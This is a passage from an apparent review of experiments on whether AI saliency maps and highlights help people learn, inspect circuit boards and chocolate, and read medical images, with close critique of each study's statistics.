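Each pixel's relevance *e(j)* is between 0 and 1. A pixel at either extreme adds nothing to the sum, while a pixel at 0.5 adds about 0.35. The algorithm therefore favours maps with sharply defined highlights over diffuse ones.

| Teaching images and feedback | Butterflies | Retinal scans | Chinese characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random images, label only | 65.2% | 51.1% | 47.1% |
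| Random images, label and map | 67.3% | 62.6% | 58.9% |
| STRICT, label only | 65.0% | 64.6% | 51.9% |
| EXPLAIN, label and map | 68.3% | 72.4% | 46.4% |
| Guessing | 20% | 33% | 33% |

Comparing the first two rows is the fairest test of the maps, because both use the same method of choosing images. Maps raised test accuracy by 11.5 points for retinal scans and 11.9 points for Chinese characters, but only 2.1 points for butterflies. These are averages without margins of error. If learners' scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, chance could easily produce a difference of two points with groups of this size, but would be unlikely to produce one of 11 or 12.

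Mac Aodha and colleagues think the retinal scans worked well because they are aligned and have no distracting background, so the maps could mark the signs of disease precisely. Butterflies appear in many poses and settings, and many learners still confused the three similar species at the end.

Good saliency maps did not make up for a poorly chosen sequence of teaching images. With Chinese characters, learners taught by EXPLAIN scored 12.5 points below those who saw random images with maps. EXPLAIN showed every learner the same sequence, and most got the fourth image wrong because it was an untypical version of the character they had just seen. The researchers then rated the clarity of the maps by hand and replaced the network's measure of image similarity with one based on people's judgments. Accuracy with EXPLAIN rose to 65.4 per cent, compared with 53.1 per cent for STRICT with the same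 similarity measure.

Müller reports that Wang and Vasconcelos (2023) also used maps as feedback while teaching people to tell similar classes apart, and that accuracy in the later test was higher after training with maps than without them. The evidence comes from only two publications, but they measured how well people do on new images without help, which is what a teacher would want to know.

### Why location helps a learner

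Saliency maps give the same kind of information to people learning to classify images as to people classifying them, but learners can do more with it. Someone classifying a single photo of a dog sees a highlight on its face and has nothing to compare it with. A learner sees many highlighted regions, each with the correct label, and can work out how they differ between classes. For example, maps of butterflies highlighted a band on the Viceroy's wings and white spots on the Queen's. The map doesn't identify the spots as the feature that matters, but it lets the learner rule out the background, the flower and most of the wing. After a few examples, the learner can find the spots without a map.

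This would also explain why maps sped up learning in Colin and colleagues' leaf experiment. If this explanation is right, maps should be less useful for teaching when the classes differ in overall shape or proportion, because no single region then contains the difference.

Mac Aodha and colleagues did not include a group that saw irrelevant highlights, so some of the gain could have come from the flashing map making people look longer or more attentively. They also tested people directly after the lessons, so the results don't show whether people would still have recognised the diseases or characters a week later.

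### Outcome feedback in other experiments

Learners in these lessons were given the correct answer after every image (outcome feedback), but participants in the main part of the study by Nguyen and colleagues were not. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026), which reanalysed 370 effect sizes from 74 studies of people working with AI, suggests that such feedback may matter beyond teaching.

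Their measure is synergy, the standardised difference in performance between a person working with AI and the better of the two alone. It is positive when the combination beats both. The people who judged dog labels with a heatmap had negative synergy because the automatic rule was more accurate than they were. Negative synergy therefore doesn't mean that an explanation made people perform worse than they would have with AI advice alone.

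Only 10 of the 74 studies gave outcome feedback. The table shows the estimated synergy with 95 per cent credible intervals. Under the statistical model, each interval has a 95 per cent probability of containing the true value.

| Conditions | With outcome feedback | Without outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.12 [−0.28, 0.34] | −0.17 [−0.37, 0.00] |
| With AI explanations | 0.30 [−0.18, 0.48] | −0.31 [−0.48, −0.11] |
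| Without AI explanations | −0.02 [−0.41, 0.28] | −0.14 [−0.40, 0.10] |

Among conditions with explanations, feedback was associated with a 0.60 increase in synergy (interval 0 to 0.94). The Bayes factor was 21, so the data were about 21 times as likely under models in which feedback makes a difference as under models in which it doesn't. Without explanations, the Bayes factor was 0.59, which slightly favours no difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations increase synergy only when feedback lets people learn how reliable the AI is.

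The researchers acknowledge that the evidence for this conclusion is tentative. Only 24 effect sizes come from conditions with both explanations and feedback, and the interval for their average includes zero. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so studies with feedback may differ from the others in ways the researchers' checks did not capture. The analysis also covers all kinds of explanation and many kinds of task. Some of the studies that gave both explanations and feedback used images of leaves or livers, but others concerned beer reviews, law school admission questions or predictions of whether offenders would commit another crime.

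Berger and colleagues also measured a different kind of learning, which is learning when to follow the AI. In three studies with data on individual trials, people increasingly followed the AI when it was more likely to be right than they were, provided they had informative signals to go by. This skill is useful only when the AI is available. The learners who studied retinal scans were tested without any AI, so their gain reflects what they had learned about the scans.

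## Do saliency maps help people find a defect or other target?

In target detection, people decide whether something small, such as a lesion or a crack in one of 81 chocolate bars, is present. Much of the difficulty is knowing where to look, so a saliency map could be more useful here than for naming an object such as a lorikeet, which most people can find in a photograph without help. Müller's review provides little evidence on this because it left out several studies of such tasks. In the three inspection tasks below, people made fewer errors overall with highlights than with the AI's answer alone, but misplaced highlights made their performance considerably worse.

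### Circuit boards and chest X-rays

The best evidence comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, December 2024), which reports two preregistered experiments with people who do this kind of work for a living. The experiments randomly assigned participants to see either an AI's score for each image or the same score with a heatmap.

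The first experiment took place at a Siemens factory in Switzerland in the summer of 2021. Forty-eight workers each inspected images of 200 printed circuit boards and approved or rejected each board. Twenty-eight of the boards had a defect, such as a missing or wrong component. Every worker also saw a picture of a faultless board for comparison. The AI's score ran from 0 (almost certainly defective) to 100 (almost certainly faultless). The workers knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could make mistakes, but not how often it did.

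In early 2024, 113 radiologists in the United States took part in the second experiment online. Each looked at 50 chest X-rays and decided whether at least one lung lesion was visible, for a total of 5,650 assessments. Seven of the 50 X-rays showed a lesion. The scores worked the same way as in the factory experiment.

| | Workers: score only | Workers: score and map | Radiologists: score only | Radiologists: score and map |
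|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| AI's correct answers followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| AI's wrong answers overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Seconds per image | 5.01 | 4.88 | 10.71 | 10.29 |

Heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points for the workers (95 per cent confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0) and by 4.7 points for the radiologists (1.1 to 8.3). The heatmaps had no detectable effect on speed in either experiment.

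Workers with maps found about 26 of the 28 defects, compared with about 23 for workers who saw only the score. The detection rate was 11.0 percentage points higher with maps, and the published standard error implies an interval of about 3.6 to 18.4 points. Workers with maps also wrongly rejected fewer than one of the 172 defect-free boards on average, compared with about eight for workers with only the score.

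The radiologists found no more lesions with maps than without them, although the data are compatible with an effect of up to about four and a half points in either direction. They improved only by raising fewer false alarms, reporting a lesion in about 14 of the 43 clear images without maps and about 10 with them. Senoner and colleagues suggest that radiologists err on the side of caution because a missed lesion is worse than an unnecessary follow-up scan.

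### Following the AI when it is right

The AI in the factory was right about 195 of the 200 boards. Its balanced accuracy was 95.6 per cent, seven points higher than the average for workers who saw only its score. These workers would have done better if they had rejected every board that scored below 90. The average worker who saw maps as well slightly outperformed the AI, as did 19 of the 26 workers in that group.

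Maps reduced errors per worker from about 13 to about three. Nearly all of the prevented errors were cases in which the worker would otherwise have overruled a correct AI answer. Workers with maps also overruled more of the AI's wrong answers, but the experiment included only five of those, so this prevented only about half an error per worker.

The medical AI also gave five wrong answers, but out of 50. Radiologists with maps overruled 50.8 per cent of them, compared with 57.7 per cent for radiologists without maps. The difference is about a third of an image per radiologist and could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that the maps helped them catch the AI's errors.

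A heatmap that mainly makes people accept correct answers is still useful. If the radiologists kept following and overruling the AI at the same rates, maps would raise the overall share of correct decisions for any AI that was right more than about 42 per cent of the time. But those rates would probably change with a much worse AI, and the rate for wrong answers is based on only five images.

These results also don't show whether people needed a map at all. Workers might have overruled the AI less often without one if they had known that it was right about 195 boards out of 200, but no group in either experiment received this information.

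### How far the factory result extends

Forty-eight workers are a small sample, but they were nearly the entire available workforce of one shift. The main analysis excluded eight other participants. Six of them ran out of time, and five of those six had seen only the score. Including all eight raises the estimated gain slightly, to 8.1 points, so the exclusions did not create the effect. The medical result is somewhat more fragile. Excluding only the radiologist who gave the same answer for every image lowers the gain to 4.0 points, which just misses statistical significance.

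The confidence intervals account for variation between people but not between images. All the radiologists saw the same seven images with lesions and the same five AI errors, and a different selection might have changed the result. In both experiments, 14 per cent of the images contained a target, which is more than workers or radiologists would normally encounter. One of the researchers received funding from Siemens.

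The factory's heatmaps also differ from most of the saliency maps in other experiments. The AI scored each board by its similarity to images of faultless boards, and the heatmap coloured the areas that deviated from them. A missing component is a deviation, so such a map comes close to marking the defect itself. The radiologists saw Grad-CAM maps, which show where a convolutional network's evidence for a lesion lay. This difference may be one reason their gain was smaller.

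Senoner and colleagues checked the medical maps against maps from two other attribution methods, using the eight images in which the AI reported a lesion. The correlation averaged 0.92 with one method and 0.63 with the other. Agreement between methods does not show that the highlighted areas contained the lesions.

The researchers also repeated the factory task with crowdworkers in July 2021 and added a group without AI. The final sample of 430 was about half of those who started, because many dropped out, failed the tutorial or ran out of time.

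| Crowdworkers saw | Balanced accuracy | Defects found |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72.4% | 53.6% |
| Score | 81.4% | 66.4% |
| Score and map | 87.6% | 77.7% |

Maps helped these laypeople almost as much as they had helped the factory workers. The laypeople also overruled more of the AI's wrong answers with maps (79.1 per cent) than without them (65.8 per cent). People evidently don't need experience with circuit boards to benefit from maps when they have a picture of a faultless board to compare. Comparing only the first and last groups would have shown a gain of 15 points, but nine of those points came from the score.

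### Highlights in the wrong place

In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023) simulated the AI and placed the highlights by hand. They needed to control where the highlights pointed to test what happens when a map is wrong, and simulated highlights allow a cleaner test than real maps.

Thirty people took part in each of two experiments. They had five seconds to decide whether a photograph of a chocolate mould with 81 bars showed a bar with a small fault. Before each photograph, they read whether an AI had judged the chocolate faulty. In only one of the two blocks of trials, a red box also marked the supposed fault whenever the AI reported one. The first experiment used six kinds of fault, from air bubbles to scratches. The second used only the hardest kind, fractures, under uniform lighting.

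The AI's verdict was right for 80 per cent of the moulds. For an eighth of those correct verdicts, the mould did have a fault, but the box was around an intact bar elsewhere. The table shows how often people made the wrong decision, and asterisks mark significant differences between the two blocks.

| Situation | Share of moulds | Exp. 1: no box | Exp. 1: box | Exp. 2: no box | Exp. 2: box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
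| Fault reported, box in the right place | 46.7% | 19.3% | 5.0%* | 32.7% | 1.9%* |
| Fault reported, box in the wrong place | 10.0% | 17.2% | 27.4%* | 29.3% | 54.1%* |
| Fault missed by the AI | 10.0% | 23.3% | 25.9% | 43.1% | 50.9% |
| No fault, none reported | 23.3% | 1.9% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| No fault, but one reported | 10.0% | 7.9% | 8.1% | 9.5% | 6.7% |

The "box" columns cover the block in which the system could show boxes, though it showed none when the AI reported no fault. In the block without boxes, people saw only the AI's verdict, so the first two rows describe the same situation.

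Across all the moulds, boxes reduced errors from 14.3 to 8.7 per cent in the first experiment and from 24.3 to 12.5 per cent in the second. They also saved 0.3 seconds per mould in the first experiment and 1.2 seconds in the second.

Most of the benefit came from faults that the AI had reported and marked correctly. Without a box, people in the second experiment missed about a third of the faults the AI had reported. They knew the AI had classified the mould as faulty, but when they couldn't find the fault themselves, they often decided the chocolate was fine. With a correct box, they only had to look at one bar. Factory workers who saw a low score but couldn't find the defect may also have decided the product was fine.

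People also approved intact moulds 0.2 to 0.3 seconds faster in the block with boxes, even though these moulds had no box. Müller and colleagues suggest that the absence of a box reassured them. A heatmap without conspicuous highlights could have reassured radiologists in the same way, which would help explain why they raised fewer false alarms with maps.

Misplaced boxes had the opposite effect, raising the share of missed faults from 29.3 to 54.1 per cent in the second experiment. Eye tracking showed that this was because people spent less time searching the rest of the mould (1.6 seconds, compared with 2.6 seconds when there was no box) and looked at the fault in fewer trials (53.6 per cent, compared with 74.9 per cent). Many of them checked the box, found an intact bar and concluded that the AI was wrong. If they had trusted the box blindly, they would have correctly answered that the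 mould was faulty.

Müller and colleagues point out that when the AI correctly warned of a fault but put the box in the wrong place, people made about as many errors as when the AI missed the fault.

In the second experiment, correct boxes prevented about 31 missed faults per hundred reported faults, and misplaced boxes caused about 25. If these rates stayed constant, boxes would do more harm than good once more than 55 per cent of them were misplaced. The same calculation for the first experiment gives 58 per cent. The rates would probably change, however, because people would learn to ignore the boxes if they were often misplaced.

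The participants came from a university's volunteer pool, and two thirds of the moulds had a fault, far more than in most factories. People who rarely see faults might search less thoroughly after a misplaced box, or stop checking the boxes altogether.

### What older research on cues found

Psychologists have studied the same mix of benefits and harms since the early 1990s, when the highlights were arrows or circles on a screen. Müller and colleagues summarise this work on visual cueing, in which people search an image with a marker that may be right or wrong. Accurate cues generally improve people's performance a lot, and inaccurate ones make their performance much worse.

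Yeh and Wickens (2001) and Maltz and Shinar (2003) found that people looking for targets in natural terrain tended to report a target that wasn't there when a cue marked something harmless. Alberdi and colleagues (2004) found that mammogram readers overlooked cancers when the computer had marked nothing. Marks on healthy tissue also led readers to conclude that a patient with cancer was healthy. Researchers call this last effect attentional tunnelling, and it closely resembles the effect of the misplaced boxes on chocolate.

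The conditions that increase the benefits of cues also tend to increase the harms. People rely more on cues that are usually right, and so make more mistakes when those cues are wrong. They also rely more on cues when the task is hard. In the chocolate experiments, both the benefit of correct boxes and the harm from misplaced ones more than doubled with the harder faults. Krupinski and colleagues (1993) marked possible tumours in medical images and found that complete circles helped people detect targets inside the circles more than broken circles did, but made people worse at detecting targets outside.

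The effect of cues also depends on the user's skill. Cues in X-ray images of luggage helped airport screeners most when the screeners were inexperienced or the targets were hard to tell from harmless objects. A second study by Alberdi and colleagues (2008) found that cues helped weaker mammogram readers but made stronger ones perform worse.

Most of the older studies compared cues with no help, so they provide less evidence about what a map adds to an AI's answer. Some luggage-screening research also included a warning that gave no location. According to Müller and colleagues, highly reliable cues usually improved performance over both no help and a warning alone, while less reliable cues sometimes did not help.

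In the chocolate experiments, unlike the terrain studies, the box did not lead people to see a fault when the AI wrongly reported one. Müller and colleagues attribute this to the uniform images. Intact chocolate bars look alike, but a tree in the distance can look like a person. The main difficulty with chocolate is finding the fault, whereas someone scanning terrain or an X-ray image must also decide what the marked object is.

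### Sonar, chess and other harder cases

Hunting for underwater mines involves this second difficulty. *AI Explainability and Acceptance* (2024) describes target-recognition algorithms that perform nearly as well as human experts but that operators are still reluctant to accept. The closely related paper *A Deep SAS ATR explainability framework assessment* examined whether heatmaps on sonar images would help people work with such an algorithm. According to Müller's review, the heatmaps did not improve performance and made people slower. One possible reason is that operators can see a suspicious object without a heatmap but still have to decide whether it is a mine or a rock, so the heatmap is one more thing to look at.

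A map also has less to add if the AI's answer already includes a location, as it does with object detectors, which draw a box around each object they name. In a study of object detectors, a team including Janet Hsiao found that seeing the output was enough to improve some aspects of people's understanding of the AI, and that saliency maps brought no further benefit. The task was AI-focused, so the result does not show how well people would find targets. In the experiments with circuit boards, X-rays and chocolate, however, the AI-only baseline gave no location, so people may have benefited from an explanation of the AI or only from a pointer to the target. The chocolate experiments suggest the pointer was enough, because boxes placed by hand still prevented many errors even though they did not explain any real model.

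Chess is an extreme case, because all the pieces are in plain view and the difficulty lies in working out what they can do. *Explain Your Move* (2019) introduced a method that highlights the pieces that matter for a chess program's chosen move. One earlier approach removes each piece in turn and measures how far the move's estimated value falls:

$$S[f] = Q(s,\hat{a}) - Q(s',\hat{a})$$

Here *Q(s, â)* is the estimated value of the chosen move *â* in the position *s*, and *s′* is the position without the piece on square *f*. Removing an important piece can lower the value of almost every move, so that piece would get a high score even if it had nothing to do with the chosen move. The new method therefore highlights pieces whose removal affects the chosen move more than the alternatives.

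Müller's review reports that one of the three methods in the experiment improved people's performance and two worsened it. A box on a broken chocolate bar shows the defect itself, but a chess player who sees a highlighted knight still has to work out why it is important. A map that highlights the wrong pieces may mislead that reasoning.

### Can people check the answer?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes a general reason for such differences. It argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the AI's answer. In its main example, an AI claims that a maze has a way out. If the AI gives only that claim, people must either trust it or solve the maze themselves. If it also draws the path, they can quickly check whether the path crosses a wall.

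Their claim concerns complementary performance, where a person with AI does better than either the person or the AI alone. Berger and colleagues call this positive synergy. Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies, most of them about text or tables. They judge that the explanation allowed verification in five cases and not in the other 24. All five showed complementary performance. Of the 24, 21 did not, and in the remaining three, people achieved it just as well with only the AI's answer and confidence score. The two results with saliency maps, from Nguyen and colleagues and from Kim and colleagues, are among the 21.

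The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves classified the explanations after the results were known. They also describe verification as a matter of degree, which makes it harder to predict which explanations should work. The inspection experiments are a useful further test because none of them is on the list.

The factory result fits the claim well. A worker can compare a highlighted component with the same place on the faultless board and see whether it is missing. The average worker did slightly better than the AI when given maps, but considerably worse than the AI when given only the score. No group of workers inspected boards without AI, but the crowdworkers' 72.4 per cent suggests that unaided inspection is much less accurate. Crowdworkers with the same maps still performed eight points below the AI, so it is not enough that an answer can be verified. Fok and Weld acknowledge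 that people also need the knowledge and motivation to verify it.

In the first chocolate experiment, people shown the AI's verdict with a box judged 91 per cent of the moulds correctly, while the AI alone judged 80 per cent correctly. They also made fewer errors than in separate blocks without any AI, so they achieved complementary performance. Seeing the AI's verdict without a box did not detectably improve on working unaided.

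The damage from misplaced boxes is also consistent with this account. A fault inside the box proves that the mould is faulty, but an intact bar inside it doesn't show whether the other 80 are intact. Fok and Weld warn that people may reject a correct answer because its explanation is wrong. They add that even people who avoid this mistake save no time, because they have to solve the problem from scratch. Consistent with this, misplaced boxes brought no significant gain in speed in either experiment.

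The radiologists' gain is harder to explain by better verification. A highlighted shadow on an X-ray doesn't prove that there is a lesion, and radiologists with maps caught slightly fewer of the AI's errors than those without, when better verification should have helped them catch more. Their balanced accuracy was 1.6 points higher than the AI's, but no radiologists worked without AI, so the experiment can't show whether they achieved complementary performance.

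Fok and Weld offer another account that fits these results better. They note that explanations tend to make people trust an AI whether or not it is right, which improves decisions as long as the AI makes fewer errors than the person. The medical AI made five errors in 50 images, and radiologists who saw only its score made about 14 or 15. An experiment could distinguish the two accounts by using an AI that is wrong more often than the radiologists are. Greater trust would then make their decisions worse, while maps that let them check the AI's answers would still improve them.

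## Do saliency maps help clinicians read medical images?

The radiologists in Senoner and colleagues' experiment raised fewer false alarms with heatmaps, but they only had to decide whether a chest X-ray showed a lesion. Clinicians also have to grade how severe a disease is or choose between several possible diagnoses. In the experiments below, run between about 2018 and early 2023, maps gave little benefit beyond the AI's advice on such tasks. The clearest gain came from arrows that a radiologist placed by hand.

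### Grading diabetic retinopathy

Diabetes can damage the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. Doctors grade it from photographs of the back of the eye on a five-step scale: none, mild, moderate, severe and proliferative, which is the most severe form. For Sayres, Taly and colleagues (2019), in *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading*, a study by a team at Google, ten ophthalmologists graded 1,796 photographs from 1,612 patients with diabetes. Five were general ophthalmologists, four were retina specialists and one was a retina fellow, a doctor training in that specialty. Each doctor saw every photograph once, in one of three conditions:

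- *Unaided.* The doctor saw only the photograph.
- *Grades only.* The doctor also saw a bar chart of the model's scores for the five grades.
- *Grades plus heatmap.* The doctor saw the bar chart and a map computed with Integrated Gradients.

The second condition is the stricter kind of AI-only baseline, because the bar chart shows the model's confidence. A panel of retina specialists had determined the correct grades.

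The table gives the main results. Its first row comes from an earlier abstract with the same title (Taly, Joseph and colleagues, 2019), which covers nine doctors and 1,804 photographs.

| | Unaided | Grades only | Grades plus heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact grade correct, patients with retinopathy | 47.5% | 56.9% | 61.5% |
| Moderate or worse retinopathy recognised | 79.4% | 87.5% | 88.7% |
| No or mild retinopathy graded below moderate | 96.6% | 96.1% | 95.5% |

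Most of the improvement came from the grades, which raised accuracy on patients with the disease by 9.4 percentage points. The heatmap added another 4.6. The abstract gives a margin of about 5.5 points around each average, so the heatmap's contribution is uncertain. In the second row, the heatmap added only 1.2 points beyond the grades, well within the margin of error. Sayres and colleagues conclude that for most cases the heatmap made the advice no more effective.

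However, Taly and colleagues report that heatmaps gave an additional benefit when the patient had some retinopathy and the model was uncertain, when the photograph was of poor quality, and when proliferative disease came with signs that doctors often miss, such as scars from laser treatment. If a doctor knows what these scars mean but has overlooked them, a map can help simply by showing where they are.

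### A benefit, a null effect and a cost in one study

Müller's review lists this study as showing a benefit, a null effect and a cost, because the result depends on the patients and the baseline. When doctors saw both the grades and the heatmap, they graded patients with retinopathy more accurately (*p* < 0.001) and patients without it less accurately (*p* = 0.006). Both comparisons appear to be with unaided reading, so they include the effect of the grades. The null effect comes from comparing the grades and heatmap together with the grades alone.

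The last row of the table counts only serious false alarms, in which a doctor assigns a grade of moderate or worse to a patient with mild disease or none. Calling a healthy retina "mild" is a grading mistake but not a serious false alarm. Many of the additional mistakes on healthy patients were probably of this kind, which would explain why the three conditions are close together in that row despite the loss of accuracy.

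The study does not show why heatmaps would lead to such mistakes, but the way Integrated Gradients works may explain them. It divides the difference in class score between the real image and a black one among the pixels, so some pixels nearly always get nonzero values, even when the retina is healthy. A doctor looking for the reason behind a highlight may mistake a harmless speck for an early sign of disease.

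The importance of the smaller gains and losses depends on how common the disease is. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients in a screening programme have moderate or worse retinopathy. At the rates in the table, doctors who see the model's grades recognise about eight more of them than unaided doctors do, and raise four or five more false alarms among the other 900. When doctors also see the heatmap, they recognise about one more patient and raise about five more false alarms than with the grades alone. These last two differences could be due to chance, but they suggest that even if the heatmap does help doctors recognise more patients, the extra false alarms could outweigh that benefit in screening.

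Doctors also took longer with either form of assistance. Nale (2018), reporting on a conference talk by Sayres, gives the increase as 10 to 30 seconds per image, which Sayres considered reasonable in return for better decisions. Time per image fell during the experiment in all three conditions, most sharply with the heatmap, so part of the delay may have come from learning to read an unfamiliar display.

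The bar chart may have left little for the heatmap to add. *Improving the Effectiveness of Diabetic Retinopathy Models* (Sayres and Krause, 2018), a post on Google's research blog, describes a patient with moderate retinopathy whom two of three unaided doctors judged healthy. The model's highest score was also for "no retinopathy", but it gave some weight to "moderate". All three doctors who saw the bar chart answered correctly. In a second example, two of three unaided doctors missed sight-threatening disease, while all three who saw the model's scores caught it. The aided doctors in both examples saw no heatmap. The post reports the gains in accuracy and confidence but doesn't mention the lower accuracy on healthy patients.

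### Do specialists need the map less?

Maps might help doctors with less training in the kind of image, since they are less likely to know where to look, but the retinopathy study gives only indirect evidence on this. According to Chief Healthcare Executive's *Google Finds that AI Can Improve Ophthalmologist's Accuracy*, unaided general ophthalmologists were right in 46.3 per cent of cases, the model in 57.9 per cent and unaided retina specialists in 62.3 per cent. These figures probably refer to patients with retinopathy, because the model's accuracy is almost the same as the 57.5 per cent in the earlier abstract. With assistance, the general ophthalmologists matched the model, while the specialists did better than it.

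General ophthalmologists could have matched the model by accepting its top grade every time. To exceed it, the specialists must have corrected some of its mistakes. But these results, which come from only ten doctors, combine both forms of assistance. They show that expertise affects how doctors use the model's advice, but not whether it affects how they use a heatmap.

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, tested the effect of expertise with 223 physicians in the United States and Canada. The group included 106 radiologists and 117 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often have to read chest X-rays at night or at weekends without a radiologist's report. Each physician reviewed eight cases, each with a short clinical history, a chest X-ray, and advice that gave written findings and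 a diagnosis. In a random half of the cases, arrows on the X-ray pointed to the area that supported the diagnosis. Half of the physicians were told that the advice came from an AI, and the other half that it came from an experienced radiologist.

A senior radiologist wrote all the advice and placed all the arrows, and the diagnosis in the advice was always correct. The experiment therefore simulated an ideal explanation rather than testing a saliency map. Gaube and colleagues analysed six of the eight cases because one X-ray was normal and had nothing to mark, and a technical fault removed the arrows from another.

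Arrows raised non-radiologists' accuracy by 5.7 percentage points (*p* = 0.042), or about one more correct diagnosis in every 18 X-rays. Radiologists gained 3.4 points, which was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.120). This does not establish that non-radiologists benefit more, because the two gains differ by only 2.3 points, and the published *p*-values imply a margin of error of about seven points for that difference. Radiologists also had less room to improve. With arrows and advice they believed came from an AI, they were right in 94.6 per cent of cases, compared with 86.8 per cent for the other physicians. On the hardest of the six X-rays, the arrows seemed to help radiologists too.

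Gaube and colleagues offer a second explanation for the smaller gain. The written findings may be enough to guide a radiologist to the right area, while other physicians may find an arrow easier to follow than a description. If so, a map would have more room to help, even with specialists, in an experiment where the AI gives only a diagnosis or a score.

The estimated benefit of arrows also varied with whom physicians believed the advice came from. In the statistical model, arrows multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 2.30 when physicians attributed the advice to a radiologist, and by about 1.31 (2.30 × 0.57) when they attributed it to an AI. For a non-radiologist at the start of a career, with average values on the other measures, arrows would raise accuracy on a typical case from about 85 to 93 per cent for advice attributed to a radiologist, but only from about 92 to 94 per cent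 for advice attributed to an AI. The difference between the two effects could be due to chance (*p* = 0.139), but the benefit of arrows for AI advice is still less certain than the paper's title suggests.

### When the AI is wrong

Physicians in this experiment received a diagnosis and said whether they agreed with it, suggesting an alternative if they did not. The advice was always correct, so agreeing was always the right answer. The arrows may have raised accuracy by helping physicians see the evidence in the image, or by making the advice more persuasive. Only the first would help when the advice is wrong. The non-radiologists also rated advice with arrows as slightly better, by 0.24 points on a seven-point scale, but the arrows made little difference to their confidence in their own diagnosis.

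Gaube and colleagues used only correct advice because a single obvious error among eight cases might have led physicians to dismiss the adviser. They expect that their participants would have followed wrong advice too. In their previous experiment, physicians often failed to reject wrong advice about the same X-rays.

A larger trial, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), did include a faulty AI. Between April 2022 and January 2023, hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. They judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was the cause. Of these clinicians, 226 saw the AI's predictions with image-based explanations and 231 saw the predictions alone (The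 Hospitalist). All of them also judged two cases without AI, which set the baseline (Physician's Weekly, 2023). Six of the other cases came with an AI prediction, some from a standard model and others from a systematically biased one.

Diagnostic accuracy was 4.4 percentage points higher with the standard model's predictions and explanations than without AI. This figure does not isolate the effect of the explanations, because part of the gain, perhaps most of it, must come from the predictions. The biased model's predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and adding explanations did not prevent this harm. The second result is more informative about explanations because Jabbour and colleagues could compare clinicians who saw the biased predictions with explanations to those who saw them without.

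This test was demanding because clinicians had to do more than the testers in Adebayo and colleagues' experiments. Both groups had to notice an implausible explanation and conclude that the model was unreliable, but clinicians also had to reach a better diagnosis without the model's help. They were concentrating on the patient rather than the model, and they saw only six predictions, too few to make a pattern easy to recognise.

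These results are consistent with Müller's finding that benefits in image-focused tasks usually occur only when the AI's prediction is correct. They also complicate the case for giving explanations mainly to non-specialists. Doctors who know less about a kind of image have more to gain from a correct explanation, but are also less able to tell when an explanation is wrong.

### A heatmap before the answer

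Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, separated the map from the AI's answer by showing the map first. The 94 participants were 40 qualified radiographers and 54 students, and the data date from 2021. Each participant judged three X-ray examinations of the arm or hand, randomly assigned from a pool of 21. For every image, they first decided unaided whether it showed an abnormality, then saw a heatmap and decided again. After going through all the images in an examination, they received the AI's diagnosis with a confidence score and gave a final judgment.

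The heatmaps came from a real convolutional network. The paper describes the method inconsistently, calling it a binary saliency map in one place and Grad-CAM in another. The network had done well on images from its own dataset but was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations, which came from an Australian hospital. Rainey and colleagues wanted to see how people would respond to a poorly performing AI. The table shows the share of correct judgments, averaged over examinations.

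| Examinations | Unaided | After the heatmap | After the AI's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 52.2% | 52.8% | 60.6% |
| AI correct | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| AI wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |
| Abnormality present | 62.7% | 58.5% | 70.3% |
| No abnormality | 47.8% | 48.6% | 53.4% |

Overall, the heatmap made almost no difference. When the AI was correct, accuracy did not change after the heatmap and rose by 13 points after the diagnosis. Rainey and colleagues write that the heatmap lowered accuracy whether the AI was right or wrong, but these averages show a decrease only when it was wrong.

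The heatmap significantly lowered accuracy on examinations with an abnormality (*p* = 0.015). Accuracy fell from 65.9 to 57.6 per cent if students and qualified radiographers get equal weight as groups, as they did in the statistical test, and from 57.9 to 54.9 per cent if every judgment counts equally. There were only nine abnormal examinations, so one or two confusing heatmaps could account for much of either drop.

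Students said that the heatmap had changed their mind in 23.5 per cent of cases, compared with 14.3 per cent for the qualified radiographers. On abnormal examinations, the students' accuracy fell from 63.3 to 50.7 per cent after they saw the heatmap, and the radiographers' fell from 68.4 to 64.5 per cent. Once they also had the AI's diagnosis, the radiographers reached 84.8 per cent, but the students reached only 59.9 per cent, still slightly below where they had started. In Gaube and colleagues' experiment, the less specialised physicians gained at least as much from the arrows marked on the images as the radiologists did. This may be because those arrows always pointed to the right place, while the students' heatmaps came from a network that was wrong almost half the time.

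A heatmap shown without the model's answer is also hard to interpret. The heatmaps appeared on every image, including those of healthy bones, whereas the boxes on the chocolate moulds appeared only when the AI reported a fault. A bright area over the wrist could mean that the network had detected a fracture there, or that it had used that area to classify the wrist as normal. In Chu and colleagues' trial, maps shown without the model's guess did not significantly help people guess ages either.

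No group saw the AI's diagnosis without the heatmap, so the study can't show whether the heatmap would have helped people who already had the diagnosis. It also can't show that the diagnosis caused all of the later improvement. By then, participants had seen every image in the examination, and a fracture that is invisible from one angle may be obvious from another. Rainey and colleagues mention this timing as a possible explanation.

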